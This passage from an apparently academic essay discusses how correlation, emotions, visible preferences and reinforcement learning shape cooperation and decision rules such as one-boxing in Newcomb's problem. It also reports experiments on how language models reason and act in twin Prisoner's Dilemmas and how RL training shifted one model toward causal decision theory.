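The argument so far assumes that agents meet others like themselves. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that Skyrms gave little reason to expect this in his explanation of why people tend to share equally. In his model, two players each demand part of a cake without knowing the other's demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole cake.

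| Own demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 ("modest") | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 ("fair") | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 ("greedy") | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

With random pairing, the whole population may end up fair, or half modest and half greedy. In the mixed population, both types average a third of a cake. A rare fair player averages only a quarter, so it cannot spread.

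Skyrms found that the mixed outcome virtually disappears if all three types meet their own kind slightly more often than by chance (r = 0.2). This happens because greedy players then waste more meetings on each other, so they do as well as modest players only if 62.5% of the population is modest. A rare fair player does well among so many modest partners, averaging 0.35 of a cake.

D'Arms and colleagues ask why greedy players would meet each other more often than by chance, since they get nothing when they do. Modest players have no reason to care whom they meet. In computer simulations where only fair players sought each other out, the mixed outcome returned. When greedy players also avoided each other, the range of starting populations that led to it grew by about 67%, and by roughly another 13% when being choosy reduced a player's payoff.

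They accept that relatives often live near each other, and that children deal with the people they learned their habits from. But Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover people who choose their strategies by reasoning, and a reasoner surrounded by modest people would do best to become greedy.

The same difficulty arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators gain by finding each other, but defectors also gain by finding cooperators. Nobody gains by meeting a defector, so something has to keep defectors away from cooperators.

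In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defended his equations as a model of people imitating each other, and argued that the cake game matters at least as much as the Prisoner's Dilemma for a theory of the social contract. In a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2007), he said that every explanation of cooperation in a true Prisoner's Dilemma depends on a mechanism that correlates the players' acts. He added that a mechanism may produce too little correlation, so each has to be examined separately.

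One mechanism is repeated interaction. "Tit for tat" players cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever their partner did in the previous round. Suppose that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, so a game lasts two and a half rounds on average. With the payoffs used here, two tit-for-tat players get 5 each and two constant defectors get 2.5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gets 4.5 and the tit-for-tat player gets 1.5. Tit for tat does better than constant defection only when more than two thirds of the population already plays it, so repetition can preserve cooperation but doesn't explain how it began.

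In a second mechanism, field mice settle in haystacks, breed there for several generations and scatter when farmers take the haystacks down. Defectors take over any haystack they share with cooperators, but haystacks settled only by cooperators produce more mice. Here too, the population may end up all cooperating or all defecting, depending on its starting mix of the two.

Both cases have the form of a game called the Stag Hunt, in which it is best to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. Skyrms describes three ways for cooperation to get started in such a game:

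- Arthur Robson's "secret handshake" is a signal that nobody else is using. Mutants cooperate with anyone who gives it and defect against everyone else. They do as well as other creatures against outsiders and better among themselves.
- Creatures may interact only with near neighbours but imitate successful individuals further away. A small cluster of cooperators can then grow, because defectors see how well those in the middle of it are doing.
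- Creatures may learn which partners are rewarding. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle showed that even very simple learners form cooperative groups if they can change partners easily enough.

Once everyone cooperates in a Stag Hunt, cooperation can survive without the correlation, because nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation has to continue for cooperation to survive. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that theories of how preferences evolve are incomplete unless they cover how preferences affect who meets whom. These mechanisms meet the objection from D'Arms and colleagues for particular kinds of population, but they don't justify assuming the same correlation everywhere, and an r above one half is unlikely when strangers meet only once.

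Population structure can promote harm as well as cooperation. One strain of *E. coli* bacteria makes a poison that kills other strains but not itself, though making it reduces the strain's own reproduction. In a well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners do too little damage to make up for this loss. In a dish where bacteria affect only their neighbours, a clump of poisoners can take over. Skyrms also describes animals that fight harder than a contest is worth, hurting themselves but hurting their opponents more. This may help them win later contests, because opponents have learned what to expect.

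### Anger, guilt and gratitude as commitments

Opponents may also recognise that someone will fight back even if they have never met him. In the 1980s, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that emotions can serve as commitments for this reason. Anger drives people to retaliate even when they will lose more than they can recover. Guilt stops them cheating when they would get away with it, and gratitude makes them return favours to people they will never need again. Acting on these emotions leaves a person worse off at the time, but if others can see that he has them, they will be less inclined to attack him and more inclined to trust or help him.

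In an example with invented numbers, a challenger tries to take an animal's food. The animal will lose 2 offspring if it yields and 3 if it fights, so once challenged, a causal decision theorist that cares only about offspring yields. Some animals, called retaliators, always fight. If challengers recognise a retaliator with probability q and then leave it alone, it loses 3 × (1 − q) offspring on average. When q exceeds one third, this is less than the 2 that a yielding animal loses. For example, when q is one half, a retaliator loses 1.5 on average.

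The calculation assumes that retaliators are rare. Suppose a challenger gains 2 if its victim yields and loses 3 if the victim fights, and q is one half. Once retaliators make up more than about 57% of the population, over 40% of the animals that challengers do not recognise as retaliators will fight. Challenging anyone is then no longer worthwhile, so animals that would have yielded are as safe as retaliators, and retaliators lose their advantage.

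Anger can work by changing what an animal wants, like the inherited appetite that Rayo and Robson describe, without replacing its decision rule. If anger makes yielding feel like a loss of 4, and fighting means a loss of only 3, an animal that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will fight. In the same way, Parfit's hitchhiker would pay his driver under CDT if he felt guilty enough about breaking his promise. In their final choice, both still pick the act that is worse when measured by offspring or money alone.

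Selection could have produced a separate commitment for each situation, such as always fighting over food, instead of general emotions such as anger. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* compares commitments to particular actions with preferences about how others fare, and finds that maximising such preferences can be stable when complicated strategies carry a cost. The same explanation plausibly applies to emotions, since one tendency to anger can cover fights over food, mates and territory.

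### Whether others can see what a creature wants

In economists' models of evolving preferences, individuals inherit their preferences and choose whatever best satisfies them, but how many offspring they leave depends only on the material results of their choices. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) traces this approach to Frank and to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who used it to explain why people reciprocate.

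Alger gives the example of two people who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other effort y, the first has (10 − y/2) × x − x² offspring. Each can see what the other wants. An ordinary fisher cares only about how many offspring he has, while a spiteful one also counts each of the other's offspring as a loss of half of one of his own.

| Pair | Effort | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
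| Two ordinary fishers | 4 each | 16 each |
| Spiteful and ordinary | 4.52 and 3.87 | 16.02 and 14.98 |
| Two spiteful fishers | 4.44 each | 14.81 each |

A rare spiteful fisher does slightly better than everyone else, because the other fisher can see that he will fish hard and so fishes less. But if nearly everyone were this spiteful, an ordinary fisher would do better, with 14.98 offspring to their 14.81. Among preferences of this type, the stable one counts each of the other fisher's offspring as a loss of 0.2. When everyone has this preference, each fisher has about 15.6 offspring instead of 16, so selection has made the whole population worse off.

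If effort by one fisher made the other's effort more productive, the minus sign in the formula would become a plus, and fishers with the stable preference would value each of the other's offspring at one third of one of their own. Everyone would then have about 46.9 offspring, compared with 44.4 if they cared only about their own. Alger and Jörgen Weibull proved more generally that when preferences are visible, only altruism can be stable if each person's effort encourages the other's, and only spite can be stable if it discourages the other's.

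Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allow a much wider range of preferences and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Robson's secret handshake suggests why. In a population that wastes resources, mutants could treat non-mutants as everyone else does while cooperating fully with each other. The fishers cannot do this because they have a fixed degree of altruism or spite toward everyone they meet.

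Dekel and colleagues find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperation does not last when players are paired at random.

Some inefficient equilibria stop being stable if there is even a tiny chance that a player sees the other's preferences clearly. Suppose each player in a population of defectors has probability p of identifying the other's type with certainty. Mutants who cooperate only when they identify another mutant lose nothing against defectors. When two mutants meet, each gives up p on average and gains 2p.

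However, Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that strict equilibria, where any player who changed their action would be worse off, remain stable if players' observations of each other's preferences are almost uninformative, however frequent they are. In the example, nearly everyone who looked like a mutant would then be an ordinary defector, so the mutants would mostly cooperate with defectors. Seeing a partner's preferences clearly but only occasionally can therefore support cooperation better than always seeing them unclearly.

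Assortment can take the place of visibility. In 2013, Alger and Weibull examined hidden preferences in populations where like tends to meet like. They found that selection favours people who maximise

(1 − k) × (payoff given what the partner does) + k × (payoff if the partner did the same)

where k equals the degree of assortment, r. They call such a person *Homo moralis*, because the second term asks what would happen if everyone acted that way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 2k − 1 more to this person than defecting, whatever the partner does. He therefore cooperates once r exceeds one half, the threshold that Skyrms's formula gives. He does so under ordinary CDT, because selection has changed his preferences.

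### Mimics

If a visible sign protects retaliators, an animal that displays the sign but yields when challenged can do even better. In the illustration, a true retaliator loses an average of 3 × (1 − q) offspring. An equally convincing mimic loses 2 × (1 − q), plus any offspring it forgoes by faking the sign. Mimics therefore have the advantage unless faking reduces their offspring by more than 1 − q. That threshold is 0.4 offspring if the sign works 60% of the time, but only 0.05 if it works 95% of the time, because true retaliators then seldom have to fight.

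If mimicry does little harm to a mimic's fitness, it eventually destroys the protection for everyone. With the gains and losses given above, a challenger gains on average from challenging animals that display the sign once more than 60% of them are mimics. True retaliators then have to fight, and they become even rarer because they lose more by fighting than mimics lose by yielding.

The secret handshake has the same weakness in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector that learns the signal gets a payoff of 3 from every creature that cooperates on receiving it, while those creatures get only 2 from each other. In a Stag Hunt, the mimic gains nothing by betraying a cooperator. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* models the ability to deceive as evolving along with what individuals want, so it doesn't have to assume that signs are reliable.

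Frank answers that some signs of emotion, such as blushing, are hard to produce or suppress at will. In his model, cheats still survive because it takes effort to examine a stranger carefully. When almost everyone is honest, people stop making the effort, and cheats multiply until careful examination is worthwhile again. The population therefore settles into a mix of honest people and cheats.

### How well people detect cooperators

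In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested people's ability to recognise cooperators. Strangers talked for up to half an hour, then each played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others and predicted what they would do. Subjects cooperated in 73.7% of their choices. Predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time. Predictions of defection were right 56.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% if subjects had guessed at random.

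These figures imply that subjects expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and 60% of those who defected. If people outside the laboratory trusted others at these rates, and if being trusted was worth b and honoring that trust cost c, trustworthy people would average 0.89 × (b − c) and cheats 0.60 × b. Trustworthy people would do better only if b was at least about three times c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, b is only twice c, so cheats would do better.

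People do worse at telling truth from lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The judges believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. At those rates, b would have to be nearly eight times c. However, many of these judges saw only short recordings of people who had little to lose, whereas Frank's subjects had talked face to face with the people they judged.

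Repeated dealings make it easier for cooperators to find each other. Skyrms cites experiments in which cooperators learned to associate with each other, and benefited from it, when they had the opportunity and the necessary information. David Gauthier's "constrained maximisers" also need such information, because they cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate.

Selection can favour travellers who intend to pay for a rescue even when drivers are poor at detecting that intention, provided the rescue is worth far more than the payment. If drivers were no better than Bond and DePaulo's judges, 61% of travellers who meant to pay would get a lift, compared with 53% of those who did not. Because the hitchhiker's rescue is worth a thousand times what he pays, this difference would be enough for selection to favour the payers over many generations.

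## What decision rule agents learn from reward

Natural selection acts on a whole creature through the number of offspring it leaves. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, usually assigns credit to each of a program's acts separately. If somebody predicts the program's choices, assigning credit this way can teach it a different decision rule from the one that selection among whole programs would favour. The rule it learns also depends on what information the predictor uses.

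### Repeated Newcomb's problem

Suppose a learner with no theory of prediction or causation faces Newcomb's problem many times. On each trial it takes one box with probability x and both boxes otherwise, and it gradually adjusts x based on its rewards.

One kind of predictor correctly predicts what the learner will do on each trial, even if the learner chooses at random. Taking one box then always pays $1,000,000 and taking both always pays $1,000, so the learner raises x until it takes one box nearly every time.

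Another kind of predictor has the learner's code but can't foresee how its random choice will turn out. She runs a copy of the code, which takes one box with probability x, and fills box B if the copy takes one box. The learner then makes its own random choice. Its average rewards depend on x:

| x | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
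| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every row. A learner that credits each act with the reward that follows it therefore lowers x, and its overall average falls. It ends up taking both boxes and getting $1,000 a trial.

The overall average is

x × (x × $1,000,000) + (1 − x) × (x × $1,000,000 + $1,000) = $1,000 + x × $999,000

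which rises with x. Suppose a designer ran many programs, each with its own fixed value of x, against a predictor who sampled from each program's own code. If she kept the highest earners, she would end up with one-boxers. A program's x affects how often it finds the million, but the learner that gives credit act by act never takes this effect into account.

A predictor may fall between the two kinds. If she foresees the actual act with probability c and otherwise samples from the code, taking one box gains c × $1,000,000 on average and costs $1,000. The learner therefore learns to take one box if c exceeds one in a thousand. Son of CDT has the same threshold when a predictor may check her forecast against its new code.

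Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, think that predictors who know only the probabilities of an agent's acts are more realistic for AI systems, which can randomise. In their example, a driverless car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. But if many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut them off. Comparing the car's careful and aggressive days doesn't reveal this problem, because other drivers respond to its general habit.

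### What the policy gradient leaves out

Standard policy-gradient methods have the same problem, even though they adjust the policy directly to raise its overall average reward.

Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable settings, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π(a) be the probability of act a under those settings. Let R(a) be the average reward for act a, given what the predictor does when she samples from that policy. The overall average is

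J = Σ π(a) × R(a)

Because both factors depend on θ, the slope has two parts:

dJ/dθ = Σ R(a) × dπ(a)/dθ + Σ π(a) × dR(a)/dθ

The first part measures the effect of performing some acts more often while the reward for each act stays the same. The second measures how the change in policy alters those rewards. In an ordinary environment, the policy has an effect only through the acts, so the second part is zero.

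The standard method estimates the slope by multiplying the reward on each trial by d log π(a)/dθ, where a is the act that the learner performed. On average this gives only the first part. If θ is simply x, the two parts in Newcomb's problem are:

first part: x × $1,000,000 − (x × $1,000,000 + $1,000) = −$1,000
second part: x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000

The true slope is therefore $999,000, but the learner estimates it as −$1,000 and lowers x when it should raise it. Many programs subtract a typical reward from each trial's reward to reduce noise, but this doesn't restore the missing $1,000,000.

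The learner could restore it by treating the choice of the predictor's copy as one of its own acts and adding a second term to its estimate, the reward multiplied by d log π(b)/dθ, where b is what the copy chose. It could instead compare its average reward over long periods, which would be about $500,500 with x held at 0.5 and about $600,400 with x held at 0.6. The first method requires the learner to find out what the copy chose, and the second requires it to keep each policy long enough to measure the result.

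With these prizes, the act-by-act learner's preference would depend mostly on chance for a long time. If x is one half, box B is equally likely to be full or empty, and the learner would need about two million trials with each act before the $1,000 difference reached twice its standard error. Bell and colleagues use prizes of 10 and 5 instead, for which about eight trials with each act are enough. In a short experiment with the original prizes, we might learn very little about a learner's learning rule from its final habits.

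### Which policies a value-based learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study "value-based" learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings in each situation and usually take the act with the highest estimate. They assume that the learner keeps trying every act, chooses the act with the highest estimate more and more reliably, and forms accurate estimates if its policy settles.

They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all optimal given that the learner follows it. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is not ratifiable, as in Jeffrey's theory. If the learner settled on it, its occasional experiments with taking both boxes would earn about $1,001,000, and its estimate of the reward for taking both would eventually rise to match. The only policy it can settle on is to take both boxes. Against a player who uses the same policy,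 the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the learner can settle only on defecting.

If the learner stops experimenting, it can settle on any policy that always picks the same act, including taking one box. It may then keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

Some ratifiable policies are also the best available. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the man will be. If Death knows only the man's probability of choosing each city, the man does best to choose each with probability 1/2, which is also the only ratifiable policy.

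But Bell and colleagues show that some learners can't settle on it. One common design usually takes the highest-rated act and occasionally tries another, so it never divides its choices evenly. Another, called softmax, gives similar probabilities to acts with similar ratings. In experiments, softmax learners settled on the best policy in a variant of the story, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax learners never settle, even though every problem whose rewards depend smoothly on the policy has at least one ratifiable policy.

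In another case, a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner. The reward is 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In simulations, learners kept switching from one favourite move to another, and learners of the first design stayed with each favourite for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that the switching never stops but haven't proved it.

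A learner that never settles on one act may still do well in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it keeps a simple average of everything each act has earned, has mostly taken one box, and seldom experiments. Its rare trials with both boxes pay about $1,001,000, because the predictor's copy of the learner nearly always takes one box. Once the average for taking both boxes overtakes the average for taking one, the learner switches. But the copy switches too, so the learner finds box B empty and gets $1,000. That is $999,000 less than one box usually pays, which cancels the extra $1,000 from each of 999 earlier trials with both boxes, and the learner goes back to taking one box.

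This learner almost always takes one box but occasionally takes both, so it never settles on a policy and doesn't contradict the theorem. It also satisfies the conditions Bell and colleagues derive for how often a learner can take each act in the long run. An otherwise identical learner that began by taking both boxes might keep doing so forever, because the box would nearly always be empty on the rare occasions when it took only one.

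Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid these failures by predicting the reward of a whole policy, but they don't know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests a different kind of learner on Newcomb-like problems. This learner finds the lowest expected reward that its beliefs allow for each policy, and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

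### Doing what has worked

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. He considers an agent that responds to a Newcomb-like problem by choosing the act that was followed by high rewards in similar problems, a tendency psychologists call the law of effect. He shows, with a proof he calls trivial, that such an agent behaves as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. The average reward that has followed an act estimates the expected reward conditional on that act, which is the quantity EDT maximises.

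Oesterheld also co-authored Bell's paper, and the two results are compatible. In both, the learner goes by the average reward that followed each act. They differ in whether the act is still evidence about the prediction once the policy is known. If the predictor foresees the actual act, the act is still evidence, and the learner takes one box. If she only samples from the policy, the act gives no further evidence about box B, so an evidential decision theorist who knew his own x would expect the same chance of a full box whatever he did, and would take both.

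A learner's past may include several policies, and this can restore the evidence. Suppose it spent 1,000 trials at x = 0.9 and 1,000 at x = 0.1, and pooled the results:

| Period | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.9 | $900,000 (900 trials) | $901,000 (100 trials) |
| x = 0.1 | $100,000 (100 trials) | $101,000 (900 trials) |
| Both periods together | $820,000 | $181,000 |

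Taking both boxes did better within each period, but taking one box looks far better in the pooled record because most of the one-box trials came from the period when box B was usually full. A learner that relied on the pooled record would take one box. The theorem about ratifiable policies rules this out in the long run, because it assumes the estimates eventually match the policy the learner has settled on.

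A learner can also assign values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues note that other researchers usually have the learner in Newcomb-like problems value whatever it actually chooses, and find that it comes to choose the option with the highest evidential expected utility. If the option is a value of x, the probability of one-boxing, the learner compares $900,100 for 0.9 with $100,900 for 0.1 and moves towards one-boxing, even if the predictor only samples from the policy. The two results therefore agree as long as "what has worked" refers to the thing the learner values. Taking both boxes works better for a learner that values acts and has a fixed policy, while taking one works better for a learner that values policies.

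*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an early experiment, tested unmodified learning programs on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility in each. The paper concludes that an agent's decisions depend most on what is rewarded and how.

Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximize a reward assigned by an overseer, who scores each act by the expected utility she calculates for it. Both her decision theory and the agent's can then influence what the agent does. Suppose she scores each choice of boxes before anyone opens box B. If she calculates causally, she scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking only box B, whatever she thinks box B contains. An agent that learned from her scores might learn to take both boxes even against a predictor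 who foresaw its every act. If she calculates evidentially and trusts the predictor, she gives taking only box B the higher score.

### Learning within learning

A slow process can shape a learner that then adapts quickly on its own. Natural selection produced animals that learn during their lives. Developers spend months training the weights of a language model, a program that learns to continue text. The trained model can then adapt to what it reads in a conversation without any change to its weights.

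The slow outer process sets the inner learner's starting point, what it treats as reward and how it assigns credit. The inner learner learns what to do in the circumstances it meets. An outer process that scores inner learners by their total reward over their lifetimes can therefore correct their mistakes.

Suppose inner learners each play Newcomb's problem for a lifetime against a predictor who samples from their current policy. Those that credit each act separately and learn to take both boxes earn about $1,000 a trial. The outer process could replace them with learners that compare whole periods, or with agents that always take one box out of habit. It could also keep the act-by-act learning and change the reward. If taking both boxes also felt like losing $2,000, an inner learner would rate it $1,000 below taking one box at every value of x, and would learn to take one box. Rayo and Robson's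 inherited appetites influence choice in the same way.

The outer process favours one-boxing only if each learner's own policy affects the predictions about it. Suppose the predictor studies last year's learners and makes the same forecast for everyone this year. Each year, learners that take both boxes earn $1,000 more than the others, so the outer process favours them, which makes the next year's forecast worse for everyone. The missing term is then missing at the outer level too, because the outer process credits each learner with its own earnings but not with its effect on later forecasts.

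This can also happen within a training run. If a developer scores each of a model's attempts separately, an attempt's score doesn't take into account that the same weights produce the other attempts.

### What language models say about Newcomb-like problems

Language models learn from human writing before they learn from reward, so their opinions about decision theory may come from philosophers and internet forums. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions for testing these opinions, now called DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents do. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theories. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

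The original study found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

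The EDT score is safest to read as a measure of how often a model rejects CDT. A high score doesn't mean that the model prefers EDT to every rival, because most of the attitude questions don't separate EDT from functional decision theory. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 attempts.

Emery Cooper, who worked on the question set, examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Cooper left out questions that ask, for example, whether an argument for one theory is convincing, since a model can accept an argument without accepting its conclusion. On 13 of the 17, Cooper thinks that EDT, its updateless version and functional decision theory all give the same answer, so a preference for functional decision theory can't explain the disagreement. One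 of these questions resembles the tobacco companies' story about a gene for smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, although Cooper thinks both EDT and functional decision theory favour smoking if a craving already reveals the gene. This suggests that Opus 4.7 gave some of its answers by mistake or out of habit, rather than by applying a theory.

### What language models do when they meet similar agents

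Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead of opinions by having nine language models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten choices at each level.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models differed:

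| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%; always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity (70% of the time); falls back to 0% above that |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level, including 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts throughout; cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

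The six models in the first row behave roughly as evidential reasoners would, and their written reasoning fits this. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify this reasoning, and found that the models mostly aimed to maximize their own payoff and seldom mentioned the total for both players. As the score rose, more of them argued that two similar players would reach the same decision. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it could not affect, as a causal decision theorist would.

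Whether an evidential reasoner should cooperate at 70% similarity depends on what it assumes the other player does in the remaining 30% of cases. This example uses the payoffs from the game against a copy, where each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3. If a player who doesn't match does the opposite, cooperating is better only above 75% similarity, as in the calculation for an imperfect copy. If a player who doesn't match always defects, cooperating at similarity s is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. Most of the models made the second assumption, though a few made the first.

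Kundu and colleagues formalized this reasoning. A player considering a new strategy assumes that the other player will switch to it too with probability b, and will otherwise keep the old one. A pair of identical strategies is stable if neither player expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, the stable pairs are ordinary Nash equilibria. When b is 1, a pair is stable only if no other strategy would be better for the players if both followed it. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is stable once b reaches one half. Kundu and colleagues found that the models' responses to changes in payoffs fitted this account, and fitted it more closely when the models reasoned for longer.

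Other results fit evidential reasoning less well. Cooperation barely depended on how the experimenters had computed the score. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the instructions described the same information as a measure of difference. A good evidential reasoner would ignore noise and treat "90% similar" and "10% different" as equivalent. The models may therefore be responding partly to the suggestion that the other agent is like them.

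These experiments also don't show whether the behaviour came from reward. A model might cooperate with its copies because its training text included arguments for doing so, or because earlier training rewarded cooperation in general. To find out, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it is trained with reward.

### Training a model against its own copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports such a comparison for Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. In one training story, Kimi plays one of two stallholders at a fair, and the other is the same model reading the same instructions. Each must either keep the standard price or cut it. Each gets 1 point if both keep it and 0 if both cut it. If only one cuts it, that stallholder gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

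For each story, the researchers collected 16 attempts from the model and graded each by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced each attempt according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose the model holds in eight attempts and slashes in the other eight. Each hold is graded against seven other holds and eight slashes, so it averages −0.07 points, while each slash averages 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training makes holding less likely and slashing more likely.

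The training does not account for the advantage of a policy of holding. If all 16 attempts hold, each earns 1 point, which is also the average, so the training does not reinforce holding. It also changes nothing if all 16 slash and earn 0. In a mixed group, slashing always earns more than holding, so the training reinforces it. This leaves out the same part of the slope as the standard policy gradient does in Newcomb's problem.

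After 70 rounds of training, the model's stated views had changed along with its behaviour. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions from DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while two moved the other way. In 18 of 20 attempts after training, the model answered that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin is irrational, an answer it never gave before training.

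The trained model's new preference for CDT depended on how the researchers worded the question. Many users of the LessWrong forum favour one-boxing. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the model said no in all 20 attempts, as it had before training. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum.

The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on anything so close to a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Ordinary training with several agents might push a model towards CDT much more weakly, although developers may do far more of it. They might also be able to reverse the effect by training for the views they want. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for its acts can change its answers about rational choice in general,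 even when a policy of cooperating would have earned it more reward.

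## How designed, evolved and learned commitments differ

An agent is born into a problem if the problem began before the agent could commit itself. Suppose a predictor reads a newborn's genes, forecasts whether he will take one box or two at the age of twenty, and puts money in box B only if it forecasts one. As *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out, no commitment he makes after birth can affect this prediction. A causal decision theorist who could rewrite himself at nineteen would remain a two-boxer, because he could have gained only by choosing his own genes.

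Someone who never foresaw a predictor could still have inherited a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If such predictors had been offering boxes for many generations, and richer people raised more children, people whose genes inclined them to take one box would have left more descendants, who would be one-boxers from birth.

A trained agent can also start out with a disposition, because most of its training happens before anyone uses it. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all chose one box when asked about Newcomb's problem. These models are now old, and a short answer doesn't show what a model would do with money at stake. But if the tendency is real, the models acquired it without planning for any particular predictor.

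The table compares the three kinds of agent.

| | Agent that rewrites itself | Evolved creature | Agent trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the policy | The original agent, by its own decision rule | Nobody; creatures with other policies left fewer descendants | A training process, using rewards that developers defined |
| Standpoint for judging it | The original agent's beliefs at the moment of modification | Results in the ancestors' environments | Rewards received during training |
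| Situations it covers | Any that arise later, though it treats predictions the rewrite could not affect as fixed | Those the ancestors often met, and others that set off the same emotions | Those in training, and others to which the habit happens to extend |
| Copies it takes into account | For a causal reasoner, those made from the new code | Carriers of the same genes | None, if training credits each act separately; all that affect the score, if it compares whole policies |
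| Whether the agent can undo it | Usually, but it sees no reason to | Partly; it can restrain an emotion but not remove the genes | Seldom by itself; developers can retrain it |

Unlike inherited and trained dispositions, the self-modifying agent's policy covers problems nobody has met before, such as counterfactual mugging. But those dispositions can already be in place when a predictor first examines the agent.

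### Reasons open to an agent with no commitment

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny asks what could still lead an agent to act as an updateless one would if it has neither rewritten itself in time nor inherited a useful disposition. One example is an agent that comes into existence in the middle of counterfactual mugging, after the coin has landed tails and the predictor has asked for $100. The agent could have received $10,000 if the coin had landed heads.

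An agent might be motivated by a general commitment to do whatever it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to. This works for offers that come after the commitment, but an agent that has already heard the result of a coin toss has no reason to make a commitment that covers that toss.

The agent might instead care about what happens in a world where the coin landed heads. Suppose it believes with probability c that such a world exists, with a counterpart of itself who will receive the $10,000 if and only if the agent pays here. If it values a dollar there at w times a dollar here, paying is worth

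c × w × $10,000 − $100

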